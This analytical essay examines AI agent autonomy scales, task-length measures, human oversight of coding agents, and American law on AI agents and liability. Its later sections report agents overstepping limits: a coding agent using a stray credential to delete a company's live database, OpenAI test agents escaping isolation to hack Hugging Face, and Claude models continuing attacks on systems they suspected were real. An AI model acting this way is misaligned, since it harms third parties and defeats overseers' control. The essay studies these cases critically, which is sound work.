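Suppose someone wants a report on how Americans use generative AI. A level 1 agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. A level 2 agent might read the articles while the user analyses the data, and tell the user when it can't get past a paywall. A level 5 agent finds the data, writes the code to analyse it and delivers the finished report.

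The essay separates autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent that has many software tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

Some products fit the levels badly. A coding agent may plan a whole job and still need the user to approve each command. According to the essay, an agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, yet this user only approves commands, which is the user's role at level 4.

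The essay also proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, software tools and surroundings. Examiners would first run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then add increasing help from a user until it passed. An agent that passed alone would be at level 5. But an agent that failed alone because its developers built it to wait for approval would get the same grade as one that failed because it lacked the skill, so the test doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability, as it is meant to.

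### Four dimensions

A single scale also leaves a lot out. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for software engineers, complains that a ladder shows how far someone trusts one agent but not how well they can run many at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four scales, each running from 0 to 5. Three of them work like this:

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
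| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Has no goal | Can't do a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task, while a person directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, while a person stays engaged and ready to take control | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | Masters a set of closely related tasks |
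| 3 | Does most tasks alone, but needs a person's input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that need different mental abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, with a person overseeing the exceptions | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Works in most domains of human mental work |
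| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Can also generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague ones | Does every mental task people can do |

The fourth dimension, efficacy, is a system's ability to perceive its environment and cause changes in it. The score depends on both how much the system can change its environment and where it operates.

| Impact | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
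|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor: local, temporary effects | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate: substantial, lasting effects | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive: close to full control | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output, make a decision or act on it. In a physical environment, the system affects tangible things directly, and some changes may be irreversible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the numbers only as a rough guide. In their matrix, complete control of a video game counts the same as a minor effect on the real world.

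They give a Waymo taxi 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but 2 for generality because it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot model from 2022, gets 2 for autonomy and efficacy, and 3 for goal complexity and generality.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues grade systems by how much of a program's course the model decides:

1. A *simple processor* produces output that has no effect on what the program does next.
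2. A *router* chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. A *tool call* system chooses which function to run, and with what inputs.
4. A *multi-step agent* decides what to do next and whether to continue.
5. A *fully autonomous agent* writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous systems, which can write and run their own code. They examined how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency. Some benefits grow because a more autonomous system can help with more tasks, but the risks to safety, security and privacy grow too, and they saw no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. Up to the fourth level, developers control which code the system can run, so they can, for example, block messages to outsiders. A system that writes its own code could cause breaches that developers never foresaw. Mitchell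 and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

This argument's threshold is a problem because Codex and Claude Code routinely write and run new code, which makes them fully autonomous on this scale even when an engineer approves each command. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe the systems they oppose as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent in a sealed test environment. Even level 5 may be justified in such an environment, according to the Knight Institute essay. The essay adds that some information may be so complex that a user who intervenes makes the result worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept full autonomy only for a system with contained effects, limited capabilities and robust alignment.

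The missile alarm is a strong argument for having a person check before an irreversible act on that scale, but it gives much less reason to stop a program from writing and running its own code to sort a spreadsheet. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly answer that constraints fail, as they did when agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, so developers should not rely on an environment just because they call it sealed.

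### Scoring the four cases

Applying Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions to the four running cases gives roughly these scores. The chatbot and the coding agent use the same 2026 model. The coding agent can change live systems without approval, but an engineer can interrupt it.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Route planner | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
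| Chatbot, one answer | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Coding agent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The thermostat scores higher than the chatbot on efficacy because it warms a real room without anyone's help. But the chatbot might explain how to make a poison, so efficacy is a better measure of how directly a system acts than of how much harm it could do. The thermostat's autonomy score is debatable because the scale combines how many things a system does with how closely people watch it. The thermostat does only one task, which suggests a 1, but nobody supervises it, which suggests a 4.

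Now suppose the company keeps the coding agent's model and its job, and changes only its permissions and approval steps.

| Setup | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a test copy of the database, no approvals | 4 | 2 |
| Reads the live database but can't change it, no approvals | 4 | 0 |
| Changes the live database, engineer approves every command | 2 | 3 |
| Changes the live database, engineer approves only deletions | 3 | 4 |
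| Changes the live database, no approvals | 4 | 4 |

Goal complexity and generality stay at 4 throughout because the model and its task don't change. Changing the agent's permissions changes its efficacy, and adding approval steps lowers its autonomy. Requiring approval for every command also lowers efficacy, because the agent's commands then have no effect until a person approves them. Efficacy and autonomy therefore overlap more than their separate scales suggest.

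The efficacy scores involve some judgement. The physical column fits a live database best, even though a database isn't a tangible object, because changes to it last and take effect without a person carrying them out. The 0 for reading is misleading, since the agent could still leak the records. The 3 for approving every command holds only if the engineer reads each one.

### How long a task can a model complete?

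The most widely quoted measure of what agents can do is METR's "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has a given chance of success, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and security tasks, times them, and then has each model try the same tasks. A curve fitted to the results has this general form:

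P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a human expert, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which its probability of success is one half), and b sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour one.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that OpenAI's o3 could complete tasks that take a person about 110 minutes, and found that this time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues published an update with longer tasks on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*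 (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

Models do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This unevenness matters more for the early part of the trend than for the latest gains.

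A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task. METR says it isn't how long an agent can act by itself, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also describes what a model achieves when testers give it a clearly specified job and leave it alone, whereas autonomy depends on what people allow the system to do. A company could let a weak model run all night without supervision, or make GPT-6 Astra ask before it opens a file. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to stop checking an agent's work.

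### How much autonomy do people give?

Early in 2026, people gave agents less autonomy than the agents could probably have handled. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The median was 45 seconds, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Anthropic pointed out that these running times should not be compared with METR's time horizon, which was about five hours at the time. Anthropic's better evidence that agents could have handled more autonomy is that the longest stretches grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually coming to trust models they already had.

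Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer steps but interrupted more. About 20% of new users let it run without approving each action, compared with over 40% of those who had used it at least 750 times. The rate of interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% over a similar range of experience. The two trends are consistent, because users who no longer approve each command have to interrupt to stop a bad one, when they could previously have refused it.

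Approving commands one at a time is a weak check. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of requests and warned that they stop paying attention. A high approval rate doesn't prove that, since most commands are harmless. Stronger evidence came in August from a test described on the website Hyrax. Human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a program that screens commands caught 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The gap between the testers and the program is very large, though the testers may have had less at stake than an engineer guarding her own database, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

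On August 14, the screening program replaced user approval as the default for individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Companies on the enterprise plan still have to turn it on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that another AI system can provide control, so Claude Code in this mode isn't fully autonomous on their scale, though a person now sees far fewer of the commands.

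People review plans more carefully than commands. According to Hyrax, users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of plans. If the difference is at least partly due to closer review, and not just to the plans being worse, a company may get more protection from having an engineer discuss the plan, as at level 3, than from having her approve a hundred separate steps.

Companies also have a financial reason to let agents check with people less often. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) describes an October study of Anthropic's staff, which found that by August their agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked, and that interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person to answer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish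 how well they oversee their agents' actions, which would help outsiders see whether supervision is keeping up.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. The agent was the coding product Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

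1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some credentials didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for a credential that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions.
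4. It sent a single command. Railway asked for no confirmation, and the volume held both the live data and its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental firms had no record of bookings for the customers at their counters. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the missing data was eventually recovered.

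Most of these details come from Crane, who had already contacted lawyers and blamed Cursor and Railway more than the model. The agent's reasons for the deletion are even less certain. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, but The Verge advises caution about details a chatbot supplies about itself.

If the agent did guess, it made the sort of mistake a new employee might make, and its permissions turned that mistake into a disaster. The same command would have produced an error message if the credential had worked only for web addresses, and PocketOS would have lost far less if its backups had been stored elsewhere. Neither change requires a better model. Crane also wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. The agent's skill contributed too, since a less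 resourceful agent might have stopped when the credentials didn't match.

PocketOS had given the agent a task in a test environment, which would earn an efficacy score of about 2, but the agent could also delete the live database, which should raise the score to 4. A grader therefore has to count every credential an agent can find, including those nobody meant it to use.

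## How does the law tell an instrument from an agent?

A lawyer looking at the PocketOS deletion would first ask whose act it was, rather than how autonomous the coding agent was. If the coding agent is an instrumentality, a thing through which a person acts, she looks for the person who was using it, as she would if a digger had cut through a cable. If it is more like an employee, who is a legal agent, she asks what the employer authorised and how much control he kept.

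American law treats software as an instrument, however capable it is. That doesn't settle whose instrument it is, because the company that makes an AI system and the customer who uses it may both have some control over it.

### Who can be a legal agent?

Most American agency law comes from judges' decisions. Courts often rely on a summary of it by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. The current version, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) shows that she wants another (the agent) to act for her, and he agrees. He must act on her behalf, and she must have the right to control what he does, including by giving him new instructions after he has started.

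An estate agent who sells a house for its owner meets all these conditions. A neighbour who looks for a buyer on his own initiative doesn't, because the owner never assented. The buyer doesn't either, because he is acting for himself. A trustee who manages the house for the owner's children also doesn't meet them if the children have no right to tell him what to do. A legal agent can sign contracts that bind the principal, and owes the principal loyalty in return.

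A principal and a legal agent must both be persons, which in law means they can hold rights and owe duties. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program can be neither. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes the comment as saying that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user faces the same legal consequences as if any other instrumentality had malfunctioned.

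This rule doesn't depend on what a program can do. A company can be a legal agent because it is a legal person, even though it has no mind, while a sheepdog can't be one, even though it pursues goals and guides its own movements. The comment begins with "at present", and a legislature could in principle give a program the capacity to hold rights and owe duties. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that forbid this for AI.

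### Why more freedom can mean less liability

The law has long dealt with workers who choose their own methods. Suppose a van driver delivering for a bakery hits a cyclist. If the driver is the bakery's employee, the bakery must pay, even if it trained him well and did nothing wrong itself. If he is an independent haulier, the bakery generally doesn't have to pay.

Whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor depends mainly on the right of control, the legal power to direct how someone does a task as well as what result is wanted. An employer has this power, but an independent contractor's customer doesn't. Courts also consider who supplies the equipment, whether the pay is by the hour or by the job, how skilled the work is, and whether the worker runs a separate business. Some independent contractors are still legal agents, such as a lawyer who negotiates for a client. Others,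 such as most builders, only promise to deliver a result.

A human principal who gives a worker more freedom over how to do the work may be liable for less. The usual justification is that whoever controls the method is best placed to prevent accidents, and that a contractor can buy insurance and include its cost in the price. There are exceptions for unusually dangerous work, for careless choice of a contractor, and for duties that the law doesn't let people delegate.

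Applying the same reasoning to AI would have the odd result of letting a company reduce its liability by removing a safeguard. A company that makes an engineer approve every command from its coding agent would look like an employer, while one that lets the agent run all night without approval would look like a haulier's customer.

Existing law avoids this because the agent isn't a person, so the question of whether it is an employee or a contractor never comes up. Even if it did, the company would probably still count as an employer, because the test is the *right* to control, and a company that turns approvals off keeps the right to turn them back on. The coding agent also has no business or insurance of its own, and only the equipment it has been given. The haulier's customer escapes liability partly because the cyclist can sue the haulier instead, whereas nobody can collect damages from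 a coding agent.

### Electronic agents

One branch of American law calls software an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, and Congress passed a similar law, E-SIGN, in 2000. Both define an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without human review at the time.

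Suppose a warehouse's program detects that paper is running low and orders 200 boxes from a supplier's program, which accepts. Under these laws, the two companies can have a binding contract even if no person knew about the order when it was made. E-SIGN also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. A thermostat that reordered its own batteries would probably qualify as an electronic agent.

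Despite its name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. The official comments on the model law describe it as a tool of the person who uses it, explaining that a tool has no will of its own. The drafters anticipated programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition in light of such developments.

The model law also protects people who make a mistake when dealing with somebody else's program. A shopper who types 100 instead of 10 can undo the order if the seller's program gave her no chance to correct the mistake and she acts promptly. The law does not give this protection to someone whose own program orders too much.

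### Amazon against Perplexity

In 2026 a federal appeals court had to decide who acts when an AI system uses a website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a user wants a kettle from Amazon, the process goes like this:

1. The user tells the Assistant what she wants.
2. The browser, which runs on her own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
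3. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
5. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

The court's account of this system draws on McSherry, Noble and Crocker's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity, says the judges found its explanation the clearest. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers.

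Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would let Amazon block it. Amazon tried other technical blocks and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. In November 2025 it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

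To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to succeed, though she thought it a close question. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she ruled this way because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, and its customers' permission wasn't enough. She relied on a 2016 case in which the company Power Ventures kept using Facebook with Facebook users' permission after Facebook told it to stop.

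Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026) reports that her injunction barred Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of the store and barred Perplexity from giving others access to them. The injunction never took effect because a week later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold while considering the case, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

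### What the appeals court decided

On August 4, 2026, three judges set the injunction aside. Judge Milan Smith wrote an opinion in which he interpreted "access" as entering a computer system or part of one, and considered who had entered Amazon's system.

Legally, the Assistant could not have been the one accessing the computer. The federal law applies to "whoever" does so, and a statutory definition extends that word to companies and other organisations but not to software. Smith called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", no matter how advanced it is.

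Perplexity, as a company, could have been the one that entered Amazon's computers. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes two ways it might have done so, both of which the judges rejected. The first was connecting directly, but the judges found that only the user's browser did that. The second was using the Assistant as its own tool, but they found that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not "by themselves" amount to gaining entry. That left the user, who enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

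The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were hacking Amazon, a shopper who asked the Assistant for a kettle might be guilty of helping. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. California's law defines access more broadly, but it still applies only to a person who accesses a computer or causes the access, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

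The judges kept their ruling narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They decided only what "access" means in these laws, based on the evidence they had about the Assistant and Amazon's website. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and they confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Because they were reviewing a preliminary injunction, they judged only who was likely to win.

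Amazon asked the court to reconsider. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes the company's complaint that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10.

The lawsuit continues in the lower court, where Amazon filed a new version of its complaint on September 21. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The same week, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, for breaking Amazon's conditions of use.

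### The tool and the connection

The judges chose between Perplexity and its users by looking at whose computer made the connection. The phrase "a tool, not a person" has attracted the most attention, but it didn't decide who won. It ruled out only the Assistant, which Amazon hadn't sued, and it couldn't help the judges choose between Perplexity and its users, who are all persons under the statute.

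Changing one fact at a time shows that the two questions are separate. The judges decided only the case in the top row, and the other answers are inferences from their reasoning.

| Situation | Is the assistant a person? | Who enters Amazon's computers? |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, as the court described it | no | the user |
| A far more capable assistant on the user's computer | no | probably the user |
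| The same assistant, in a browser on Perplexity's servers | no | open, possibly Perplexity |
| A human shopper in an office, with the user's password | yes | the shopper, and perhaps her employer |

Moving the browser from a laptop to a data centre could change who is liable, even though the Assistant would have the same abilities and act just as independently. Wu points out that AI agents increasingly run on their providers' machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, works on its own virtual computer. A test based on location may therefore soon produce different results for products that look identical to their users.

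The law also gives companies a reason to design around it. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, advises makers of AI agents to avoid direct connections between their servers and other people's websites. This may lower a company's risk of being sued, but it doesn't make the product safer for anyone else.

The British law firm Bristows sees a tension in the ruling. The judges found that the Assistant can't navigate Amazon without Perplexity's instructions, but they attributed everything it does there to the user. The right of control sharpens this tension, because the user chooses the result, such as buying a kettle, while Perplexity's servers decide each click needed to get there. If the Assistant were human, that would be an argument for calling it Perplexity's employee, lent to the user. But the user can stop the Assistant at any moment, and it does nothing until she gives it a task.

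Amazon made a similar argument. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that it compared users to intermediaries between Perplexity and the store. Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address at checkout. EFF notes that the judges thought instructing the Assistant didn't give Perplexity the kind of control that would count as access. But Wu observes that they left open whether a provider's control might be enough in a case with different facts. Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look more closely at how much providers do for their users, and warns that a provider could cross a still undefined line and become the legally relevant actor.

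Wu would replace the test of location with the agency-law question of on whose behalf the agent was acting. Courts would presume that a provider carrying out a user's task shares her authorisation to use the site, unless the provider used her session for its own ends. The presumption would cover an assistant that buys the kettle for the user. It would fail if the assistant also copied every kettle price into a database that Perplexity sells, because the assistant would then be acting for Perplexity too.

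This is a better test than location because it depends on what the system does and for whom. The software remains an instrument, and the limits on delegated authority apply to the company behind it. However, the test is much better at detecting disloyalty than bad judgement. Suppose the assistant opens a store credit card in the user's name to get 10% off the kettle. It acted only for her, but she would still be horrified. The PocketOS deletion was a similar mistake, since nobody at Cursor or Anthropic wanted the data deleted.

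### When the software vendor is the legal agent

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the status of a company rather than a program. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023.

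The plaintiff wasn't seeking a job at Workday itself, so he needed a reason why laws about employers should apply to it. Those laws also cover an employer's "agent". In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was an agent because employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. She rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

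Lin's reasoning depended on what the software allegedly did. A spreadsheet's maker doesn't become a legal agent because an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort candidates. But Workday's software, according to Mobley, did more than apply employers' criteria mechanically, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin saw no good reason to treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people, and she worried that doing so would gut the laws against discrimination.

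In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday was the employers' legal agent or whether its software discriminated. Workday denies that the software discriminated and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

If Mobley's theory succeeds, the more a program decides, the more its maker will be exposed to liability. In the Amazon case, the program's sophistication didn't affect the result. A customer is usually less liable for a human contractor who has more freedom over the work. These rules don't contradict one another, because each settles a different question. The hacking law is about who entered a computer, the discrimination laws are about who took part in hiring, and the contractor rule is about who should pay for an accident. But nobody could combine them into a single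 scale on which liability rises or falls with autonomy.

In both lawsuits, the software is an instrument, and the parties dispute which company or person it belongs to. Patent law shows that there may be no such person.

### An inventor's instrument

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents that named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that an inventor must be human. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued new guidance describing AI systems as instruments that human inventors use, comparable to laboratory equipment and research databases.

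To count as an inventor, a person must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete thing. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and it proposes one she would never have thought of. Calling the system her instrument doesn't make her the inventor. If neither she nor any other person conceived the molecule, it has no inventor and nobody can patent it.

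Even when the law clearly treats a system as an instrument, what it attributes to the user depends on the rule being applied. Contract law can attribute a program's action to its user without her knowledge, so a badly programmed ordering system can bind her to buy paper she never wanted. Patent law requires an inventor to have thought of the invention herself, so a user can't be the inventor of a molecule she never thought of, however good the research system that produced it. Laws that require intent raise the same difficulty because they also depend on what was in the user's mind.

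### Should agency law change with autonomy?

Some scholars think the instrument label no longer fits systems that make choices. Samir Chopra and Laurence White developed the most detailed alternative in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They would let courts keep treating simple programs as tools but treat a program with real discretion as a legal agent for some purposes, without giving it the full rights of a person.

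The best argument for treating AI systems as legal agents concerns unwanted contracts. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to spend no more than $500 on a sofa, and it orders one for $5,000. If the agent is just her instrument, she may be bound as if she had placed the order herself. If it were a legal agent, a court would ask about its authority. She would be bound if she had led the seller to believe that the agent could spend that much, but not if the seller knew about the limit. That seems fairer, and it would give sellers a reason to check the agent's authority.

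If a human agent lacks authority, though, the seller can sue him, because a person who makes a contract in someone else's name implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so. A shopping program has no money, so excusing the user would leave the seller with the loss unless the program's maker had to pay. In that case, the maker's responsibility, rather than the program's new status, would determine who bears the loss.

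Anat Lior draws a different lesson from agency law in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). She would hold the people behind an AI system liable for harm it causes even if they weren't careless, as employers are liable for their employees. This avoids rewarding companies for giving up control, but it does so by treating every system as an employee and never as a contractor.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law mainly to diagnose problems. A principal usually knows less than the agent about what the agent is doing, has to leave some decisions to it, and can't be sure it is loyal. Kolt finds all of these problems in AI agents and doubts that the usual remedies will work. An employer can offer a salesman a commission, monitor him or sue him, but commissions and lawsuits have little effect on a program, and people struggle to monitor one that makes thousands of decisions an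 hour for reasons they can't inspect. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal arrangements to make agents' activity visible and to allocate liability. The diagnosis is convincing, and it applies even if courts don't treat any program as a legal agent.

Simon Chesterman accepts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020) that legislatures could make AI systems legal persons, as they did with companies, but he argues that nobody has given a good enough reason to. His strongest objection is that if an AI system could bear responsibility, people and companies would have a motive to shift their risks onto it. Chopra and White's proposal stops short of personhood, but the objection applies to any status that lets a program's own authority or independence reduce what its user owes.

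Deven Desai and Mark Riedl also reject personhood in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), and they argue that AI agents are easier to control than people fear. To book a flight, an agent has to use the software of an airline and a bank, and either system can require a password, set a limit or refuse the request. They think these checks could restrain software better than legal rules restrain human agents. The checks work only where someone has built them, as PocketOS found when its hosting company's software deleted a live database without requiring confirmation. But that is a reason to hold the people who build and connect these systems responsible for the missing checks, as Desai and Riedl also argue.

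The critics of tying liability to degrees of autonomy have the stronger case. Agency law's ideas about authority and loyalty are useful, and courts can apply them to the companies that provide AI systems, as Wu suggests. But a company that uses a coding agent largely decides how independent the agent is. If greater autonomy reduced the company's liability, the company would have a reason to stop requiring human approval of the agent's actions. This problem doesn't arise with human workers. A haulier, for example, is independent because he has his own business, and his customers can't make him independent by supervising him less.

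## Who is responsible when an AI system chooses its own means?

A cyclist hit by an independent haulier can at least sue the haulier. If an AI system causes harm by a method nobody asked for, its developer and its user can both truthfully say they didn't choose that method. Two disclosures in July 2026 showed that this problem is no longer hypothetical.

### The July 2026 intrusions

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company reduced the usual safeguards on several of its models to test how well they could hack. OpenAI intended the models, running as agents, to work separately and without internet access, on problems so hard that some may have had no solution. The agents found ways to reach the internet and each other, and some that were stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and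 data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

At a Senate hearing in September, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that around 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). No person told them to. The attack didn't improve their scores, because most already had the answer they needed. Many continued because they misjudged how OpenAI would grade them. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but that its goal was to find a solution.

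The news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. It had told them that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests.

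The three Claude models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected the same but convinced itself otherwise, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. An unreleased research model worked out that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents that nobody designed as a comparison.

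### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias saw a problem of this kind coming. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines break the usual link between a machine's behaviour and the people who make or operate it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave.
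2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict it.
3. People who can't predict a machine's behaviour don't have enough control over it.
4. So we can't fairly hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible.
5. The machine can't be responsible either, so nobody is.

Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

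A thermostat creates no responsibility gap, because if it overheats a nursery, either somebody set the dial wrongly or the manufacturer made it badly. Today's coding agents don't quite fit the argument either, because their networks usually stay fixed while people use them. But the second step still applies in a modified form. Developers don't write a model's behavior line by line, and an agent working for days will encounter situations that no tester tried.

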